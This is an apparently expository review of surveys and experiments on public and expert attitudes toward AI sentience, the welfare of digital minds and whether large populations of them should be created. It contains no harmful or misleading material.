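Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether society should protect the welfare of various groups "for their own sake". They defined welfare as a group's rights, interests or well-being.

| Group | Public: agree | AI researchers: agree |
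|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96% | 98% |
| Animals | 91% | 91% |
| The environment | 91% | 90% |
| Business corporations and organisations | 49% | 47% |
| AI with subjective experience | 43% | 46% |
| AI without subjective experience | 22% | 12% |

The question assumed that the AI had subjective experience, so if people took it literally, doubt about whether such AI will ever exist doesn't explain the low figure. The percentages count how many people agree that a group deserves protection, not how much protection they would give it, so they don't show that people value an AI's pleasure half as much as an animal's.

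The definition may have lowered the figure, because it counts an AI that could see colours but never felt pleasure or pain as having subjective experience. A respondent who pictured such an AI might reasonably think it had no welfare to protect. In other answers, more than a fifth of the public said they would protect the welfare of AI that experiences nothing at all, and nearly everyone would protect rivers and trees. Many people evidently had something other than happiness and suffering in mind.

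Respondents were also much more willing to give these systems duties than protections. When asked to assume they were confident that an AI had subjective experience, 85% of the public said it should have a responsibility to treat all other beings well, but only 48% said the law should protect it from harm and mistreatment.

In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), Ladak, Harris and Anthis studied what makes harming an AI seem wrong. They showed 1,163 participants descriptions of AIs that varied in 11 features, such as how autonomous they were and whether they expressed emotions. Each feature made harming the AI seem more wrong. The method is good for comparing features, but it measures only one side of the asymmetry that philosophers discuss, because a participant could think it terrible to torment a digital mind and still see no value in creating a happy one.

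### Would people believe that the minds could feel?

Many people doubt that a computer could ever have experiences, but the share depends heavily on how the question is asked. In the census-matched AIMS sample of 2024, 35% said that sentient AI was possible, 25% said it was not, and 40% were unsure. In PRISM's interview *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Caviola says that only about 23% of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible in principle. Yet when Dreksler and colleagues asked for a probability, the median member of the public gave a 60% chance that an AI with subjective experience would exist by 2100. Perhaps people who are unsure pick a middling number when asked for a probability, but don't say "yes" when offered a simple choice.

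People are more sceptical when they consider a particular machine, even an imaginary one. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports five experiments in which 3,455 participants imagined interacting with future systems that were indistinguishable from humans in behaviour, appearance and functionality. On average, they still thought these systems had very little consciousness.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*. In the first of their six experiments, participants saw a photograph of a human and were told that it showed either a human or an advanced humanoid robot. Those told it was a robot felt less comfortable about interacting with it, although the pictures were the same. Later experiments traced this discomfort to a belief that robots lack qualities that are hard to observe, such as consciousness, a soul or empathy, and traced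 that belief to the fact that robots aren't biological.

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people deny robots these capacities because it suits them. That conclusion seems too strong for most of the evidence. Participants might sincerely believe, as some scientists do, that only living things can be conscious, in which case a machine that behaves exactly like a human would give them no reason to change their minds. The sixth experiment supports the researchers' interpretation better. When robots were described as workers in hazardous environments, participants thought them less able to comprehend being harmed and felt less moral concern for them. A dangerous job is no evidence about what a robot can understand, so participants may have judged the robots this way to make using them for dangerous work easier to accept.

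In the fourth experiment, describing the robots as capable of consciousness made participants more comfortable with them, but worries about human distinctiveness remained. Researchers who ask about happy digital minds therefore can't assume that people who are told a machine has feelings will treat it like anyone else with feelings. Dreksler and colleagues add that questions which emphasise pleasure or pain may make people more sceptical than questions about experience in general. If so, people will find a happy digital mind especially hard to believe in.

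### Who owns a creature that does harm?

People may also think of a created mind as somebody's property. *The Moral Standing of Created Agents* (2026) reports seven experiments with 2,499 American participants. Most used a story about Eliza, a biologist who makes a living creature called Krugon out of organs from dead people. Krugon leaves her laboratory and does something good or bad. In the second experiment, he either saves a dog from drowning or drowns it. Participants then said how much they agreed that Eliza owned him.

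They agreed more strongly when Krugon had done harm. The remaining experiments mostly tested explanations for this:

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Participants judged ownership and blame together | They still said that Eliza owned the harmful Krugon, so they weren't using ownership as their only way to blame her |
| 4 | The organs came from a morgue, or from prisoners or donors | The source of the organs made no clear difference |
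| 5 | Eliza hoped that Krugon would be violent, or peaceful | Harm increased ownership only when she had hoped for violence |
| 6 | Eliza made a bear-gorilla, a land octopus, a mould or a vine | Harm increased ownership for all four |
| 7 | A circus captured Krugon and made money from him | Participants gave Eliza *more* rights over the helpful Krugon, although they were less inclined to say that she owned him |

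The researchers favour the explanation that calling someone an owner can be a way of marking them as answerable for damage. The last experiment fits this well, because ownership went up while the rights that normally come with it went down. The researchers admit that the fifth fits less well. They also never described a creature that did neither good nor harm, so it could be that helpfulness makes a creature seem less like property and harmfulness changes nothing.

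These results may not apply to digital minds. In a supplementary experiment with robots, harm had no effect on ownership, perhaps because people see a robot as an ordinary manufactured object that belongs to its maker however it behaves. None of the seven experiments measured whether people thought Eliza should have made Krugon, or whether they thought the world was better with him in it.

### Four reasons to say no

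Someone could oppose creating digital minds for at least four reasons, and what would change their answer depends on the reason.

| Reason | What should weaken the opposition | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| The minds would endanger humans | Assurance that they could not harm anyone | Beliefs about danger, in AIMS and by Dreksler and colleagues |
| The minds would suffer | Assurance that they would be happy | Moral concern for AI in AIMS, but not whether it leads people to oppose creation |
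| The minds would not really feel anything | Convincing evidence that they do | Beliefs about whether AI can have experiences, in several surveys |
| Their happiness would add no value | Nothing about how happy they would be | Nothing directly |

People who expect digital minds to be dangerous or to suffer have a reason to oppose creating them. Those who think the machines would not be conscious, or that new happy lives don't improve the world, merely lack a reason to support it. They could still oppose it because digital minds would always cost something, if only electricity, and they would see no benefit to justify the expense. Someone who accepts that happy digital minds would be valuable might also object to the cost, because the money could help living people first.

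Perceived danger is the best-supported explanation for opposition to creating AI with subjective experience. Most of the public (59%) thought such AI would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI, and Pauketat reports that people's perceptions of AI risk predict their support for strong regulation, including a ban on developing sentient AI. But seeing extra danger isn't enough on its own to make someone say developers should never build these systems. 41% of the public said that, so at least about 18% saw the extra danger but didn't say "never". Among AI researchers, that minimum is 29%.

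Dreksler and colleagues say they can't separate concern for humans from concern for the AI systems. The most popular statement, supported by 85% of the public, was that developers should introduce safeguards now against "the harms and risks", which left open whether humans or AI systems would be harmed. Their data could still help a little. Each person saw seven of the 14 statements, so about 23%, or roughly 180 members of the public, rated both the statement about danger and the one about never building. If those who saw no extra danger were as opposed to building as those who did, their opposition must have another cause. The researchers plan to release the data once a journal publishes the article.

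The AIMS comparison of samples doesn't separate the two concerns either. Prolific users were less likely to support a ban, but they were also less worried about AI and less concerned for its welfare, so either difference could explain their lower support.

Disbelief that AI could be sentient is probably not the main reason people support a ban. Only a quarter of the AIMS sample said outright that sentient AI was impossible, and people who believe that would seem to have little reason to want a law against it. Disbelief matters more for whether people would see any benefit in digital minds, which nobody asked them about.

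One question in the Dreksler survey comes close to isolating people's fear that computer minds would suffer. Respondents imagined that it was 2034, that they worked at a technology company, and that they had come to believe its largest AI model might have subjective experience. Some then read that the company had safeguards to make negative or painful experiences less likely, some read that it had none, and some read nothing about safeguards. Everyone said how much they supported the project. If the safeguards raised support, people must have objected partly to the minds' possible suffering, but the article doesn't discuss the answers. A model that is less likely to be in pain is also not necessarily happy. And because the model already exists in the scenario, someone might oppose the project without thinking that creating the model had made the world worse.

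None of these surveys appears to have told people that the minds would be happy, so there is almost no evidence on whether people think digital happiness adds no value. The closest is that 32% of the public disagreed that society should protect the welfare of AI with subjective experience for its own sake. Some of them may think that happiness in a computer doesn't matter, but others may have been thinking of legal rights or may not have accepted the question's assumption that the AI had experiences.

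Participants in the population experiments, by contrast, knew exactly how happy each newcomer was, but the newcomers were always people. A researcher could combine the two kinds of study by reusing the world of a million people at 0 and making the newcomer at +100 a digital mind that will never affect anyone else. This would rule out danger and suffering as reasons to object. Participants would also need to say whether they accepted that the digital mind was happy. A second group would rate a human newcomer at the same level. If those who accepted that the digital mind was happy still rated it lower than the second group rated the human, they would be giving happiness less value because it occurred in a computer.

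## What do the findings predict about large digital populations?

Researchers do not seem to have asked the public to judge a large population of happy digital minds, so the four predictions in the table are inferred from what people said about humans in experiments by Caviola and colleagues. The predictions assume that people accept the minds feel what the proposal describes, and that creating them would neither endanger existing humans nor require any sacrifice from them.

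| Proposal | Closest result with humans | Inference about the average response |
|---|---|---|
| A few very happy digital minds | Adding one blissful person to a world of ten billion scored 4.74, against a midpoint of 4 | Mild approval |
| 10 billion happy digital minds instead of 1 billion equally happy ones | The same choice between human civilizations scored 3.71, slightly favouring the smaller | Near indifference |
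| 10 billion digital minds with good lives, but less happy than the average human | Participants leaned against such additions when comparing civilizations, but welcomed them in general terms | Mild approval or mild opposition, depending on the question |
| A population that is 70% happy and 30% suffering | Participants required 61.8% happy people when feelings were mild, and about 75% when they were extreme | Acceptance if the feelings are mild, rejection if they are extreme |

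### A few happy minds, or ten billion

Approval of the first few minds could easily disappear. In the experiment with the world of ten billion, the new person simply appeared, but a digital mind needs a developer who decides to build it. That is closer to the pilot study in which a machine creates people at the push of a button. In that study, creating a happy person scored only 4.4 and creating an unhappy one scored 1.4.

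The two sets of scores imply very different attitudes to risk, if people treat a score's distance from the midpoint as an amount of good or bad and weigh it by how likely it is. In the machine scores, a happy mind is 0.4 points above the midpoint and a miserable one is 2.6 below, so people would oppose creating a mind once its chance of being miserable passed about 13%. In the scores from the ten-billion world, the distances are 0.74 and 0.86, so people would accept a chance of up to about 46%.

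A developer would struggle to promise even the higher figure. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The experts did not agree on whether the welfare of digital minds will be positive or negative overall, though they leaned slightly towards positive.

Whether people would prefer one billion or ten billion digital minds depends on why participants disliked very large populations. If the reason was overcrowding, people might slightly prefer ten billion, because software doesn't need houses or farmland. But ten billion minds would need a great deal of hardware and electricity, so some people might worry about those resources instead. Even if the average response was indifferent, many people would probably have clear preferences, as in Study 3c.

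For the third proposal, suppose there are 8 billion humans at an average of +50, and someone wants to add 10 billion digital minds at +20. Total happiness would rise by half, but the average would fall from 50 to about 33. People comparing the two worlds might well object, as participants did to adding people at +10 to a civilization at +100. But a public debate would probably be more like the general question, because the humans already exist and the digital minds would clearly be an addition. When participants considered added people in that way, they were mildly in favour of adding them.

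People also might not average across humans and digital minds. Someone who thinks of the two as separate groups would see human happiness as unchanged.

A stronger objection could arise because designers, unlike parents, may be able to choose how happy the minds they create are, such as +100 instead of +20. This strengthens Bruers's point, as Reinstein summarizes it, that judgments depend on the other options. People might reject the less happy minds if the same computers could run happier ones.

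### Three billion sufferers

If the fourth population also has ten billion members, three billion of them are suffering. The population meets the average threshold for mild feelings (Study 1c) but not the one for extreme feelings (Study 1a), so the prediction depends on whether people imagine mild or extreme suffering.

We can't tell from either average how many people would accept the population. If five of ten voters require 51% happy people and the other five require 73%, the average is 62%. A population with 70% happy people is above that average, yet half of the voters would reject it. If six voters instead require 65% and four require 92%, the average is almost 76%. The same population is now below the average, but six of the ten would accept it.

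Many different sets of answers would match the average and standard deviation of the real ones, and the share of people who would accept 70% varies widely among those sets. The table shows the lowest and highest possible shares for the population versions of the two studies, assuming that nobody required less than 50%.

| Study | Average share of happy people required | Share of participants who would accept 70% |
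|---|---|---|
| 1c (mild feelings, equally intense) | 61.8% | Between 47% and 96% |
| 1a (extreme feelings) | 75.6% | Between 15% and 71% |

The population could therefore lose a vote in Study 1c or win one in Study 1a. Counting the answers in the published data would give the actual shares.

Even then, those participants weren't deciding whether to create a world. Participants in the button pilot were asked about that, and their median answer was 100 to 1. This population's ratio is only 2.3 to 1, so most people would probably refuse if they saw themselves as choosing whether to create it.

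### If digital minds were much happier than humans

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. They might cost less to keep alive and could think thousands of times faster, fitting many years of experience into one calendar year. Designers could also leave out the boredom and tolerance that make human pleasures fade.

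More speculatively, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital minds might feel pleasures more intense than any a human brain can produce. They argue that evolution favored intense pain more strongly than intense pleasure, because an animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose every future chance to reproduce, while no single meal or mating matters nearly as much. An engineer could make the two equally strong. People who believed this might ask for fewer happy minds per suffering one than they do for humans, because their demand for more happiness seems to come partly from seeing suffering as more intense.

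Very happy digital minds would also change what averagism recommends. The table again assumes 8 billion humans at +50.

| Population | Total happiness (billions of points) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 400 | 50 |
| Humans and 10 billion digital minds at +20 | 600 | 33 |
| Humans and 1 billion digital minds at +95 | 495 | 55 |
| Humans and 10 billion digital minds at +95 | 1,350 | 75 |
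| 10 billion digital minds at +95 and no humans | 950 | 95 |

When the digital minds are happier than humans, adding them raises both the total and the average. An averagist would prefer adding ten billion of them to adding one billion, though she would be indifferent between two separate civilizations of those sizes with the same average. So people's averagist leanings should count in favour of this proposal, even though they count against the third.

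The average is highest in the last row, where there are no humans at all, and once the ten billion digital minds exist, every new human with an ordinary life lowers it. Few people who lean towards averagism would accept what this implies about humans, so averagist leanings would probably help the case for very happy digital minds only until somebody pointed out the implication.

### Where the comparison with humans could break down

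Many people may not believe that digital minds are happy, even if a survey tells them to assume it. In the PRISM interview, Caviola describes the main experiment from *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*. More than 1,000 Americans imagined working in the year 2100 with a warm, slightly shy colleague called Emma, and then learning that she was an AI. They rated the extent to which she had real feelings on a scale from 0 to 100. Emma scored barely above ChatGPT, which scored about 10, while an ant scored about 45.

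Other participants read that they had been close to Emma for a year, that she was an exact digital copy of a human brain, and that all experts agreed she was conscious. She still scored slightly below the ant. She scored above it only when participants read that she was a childhood friend whose neurons surgeons had gradually replaced with chips.

If people think of digital minds this way, ten billion of them may seem about as important as ten billion ants. Doubt would then weaken both support for the happy populations and opposition to the one with three billion sufferers. However, participants differed a lot around the averages, and many gave Emma very high ratings. Caviola also thinks views could change quickly once people form real relationships with such systems.

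People can also be reluctant to mistreat an AI they don't think is conscious. In another experiment Caviola describes, participants could earn an extra five cents in each of three rounds by pressing a button that made a chatbot beg them to stop. Most rated its capacity to suffer at or near zero, yet on average they pressed the button in only about half the rounds. Many said they didn't want to be the kind of person who does that. This reluctance gives people a reason to object to a suffering digital population, but not a reason to welcome a happy one.

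A preference for humans and other animals could also reduce support for large digital populations, even if people accepted that the digital minds were happy. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 73% of the public strongly agreed that society should protect animals for their own sake, but only 16% said the same of AI with subjective experience.

Harm to existing people could matter more than either of these. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if digital minds multiplied quickly, a basic income paid equally to them and to humans would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. Digital minds could also outvote humans in a democracy. Someone who gives priority to existing people could therefore oppose creating very happy digital minds, even while thinking that they would improve the world.

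Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. A totalist would lose almost nothing by agreeing. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find it at least 90% as desirable as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. The public probably wouldn't see it that way, because people often respond to proportions more than to absolute amounts, and 0.01% sounds insulting even if it would make everyone wealthy.

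Finally, people might distrust whoever creates the minds. In the population experiments, the researchers told participants how happy everyone was. In reality, a company would probably make that claim, since the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey widely expected companies to produce most of the early digital minds. Caviola mentions the risk that companies will make their AIs look happy to please customers, regardless of what the AIs feel. None of these studies measured how much such distrust would reduce support.

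### What experts expect the public to think

Caviola and Saad also asked their experts to predict public opinion. The experts imagined that developers use machine learning to create the first digital mind by 2040, and forecast opinion ten years later. About 50 of the 67 experts answered these questions.

| Forecast for ten years after the first digital mind | Median |
|---|---|
| Citizens who believe that digital minds exist | 60% |
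| Citizens who think digital minds should have basic protection from harm | 50% |
| Citizens who think they should also have civil rights, such as self-ownership | 30% |
| Chance that digital mind rights are among the five most contentious issues in US politics | 37.5% |

The first forecast implies a large change in opinion, because only about 23% of ordinary people now think AI consciousness is possible even in principle, according to Caviola. But the experts disagreed widely, especially about politics. *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society*, a book chapter, predicts lasting disagreement, partly because people's economic, political and emotional interests will lead them to different views.

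The experts also expected people to underestimate how much digital minds as a group can benefit or suffer. On a scale from 1 (strongly underestimates) to 7 (strongly overestimates), their median forecast for the typical citizen was 2. Some cited people's weak response to large numbers, which also appeared in the population experiments. The error could matter soon after the first digital mind arrives, because the median expert thought that within five years of that point digital minds could have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans.

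These forecasts are about belief and protection, so they don't show whether the public would be glad that the minds exist. The experts were not eager to create them. Only eight out of 65 thought a moratorium on digital minds until 2040 would be bad. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who consider digital minds especially important, which makes the experts' caution more striking.

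Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, are more familiar than most people with arguments for creating huge happy populations. Yet in one year's EA Survey of this community, 22.2% agreed and about 47% disagreed that most expected value in the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological entities. The most engaged respondents were almost evenly split (32.7% agreed and 33.6% disagreed), and those who considered AI risk a top priority leaned towards agreement (36.6% to 29.6%).

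Respondents could disagree with that statement without being hostile to digital minds. Expected value depends on probability, so one respondent might think that happy digital minds would be wonderful but are unlikely ever to exist. Another might expect billions of them and still think that humans will account for most of the value.

### Would the public put preventing the worst outcomes first?

The Center for Reducing Suffering argues from the population experiments that if governments represented people's views about population, they would care more about preventing huge miserable populations than about creating huge happy ones. This is a claim about what democratic institutions would do, and the Center doesn't argue that popularity would make the policy right.

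The comparison itself has good support. At the largest sizes in Study 3a, participants clearly wanted fewer unhappy people but had no wish for more happy ones. The button and machine pilots point the same way. The Center also cites a survey of 14,866 people about what a future civilization should strive for, in which minimising suffering was the most popular aim, though only about a third put it first.

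Other results from the same experiments don't fit the argument well. Participants in Study 3c were nearly indifferent between 1,000 people at −100 and a billion at −50, and those in Study 3d preferred the larger of two miserable civilizations. Someone whose priority was to avoid large miserable populations would have chosen the smaller one both times. The Center's essay relies on Study 3a, where everyone was equally unhappy, so a larger population could not improve the average.

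These results matter for digital minds because a terrible future might well contain suffering of many intensities. If people judge such a future by its average, they could think that adding billions of moderately miserable minds would improve it. They would probably reject that idea if it were put to them as a general principle, as participants in Study 3d did, but a government that simply followed survey answers could act on either judgment.

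Even if people think an outcome is worse, preventing it may also not be the priority. Suppose they give three times as much weight to preventing a vast miserable population as to creating an equally vast happy one. They should still put the happy population first if the same money would raise its probability by five percentage points but cut the risk of the miserable one by only one point. The Center's argument doesn't address these probabilities, and the experiments couldn't measure them.

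Policies to stop developers from creating digital minds that suffer would probably attract more support than policies to create happy ones. People could support welfare rules, but they could also support a ban on creating any digital minds. About two-thirds of Americans already say they favour a ban on sentient AI.
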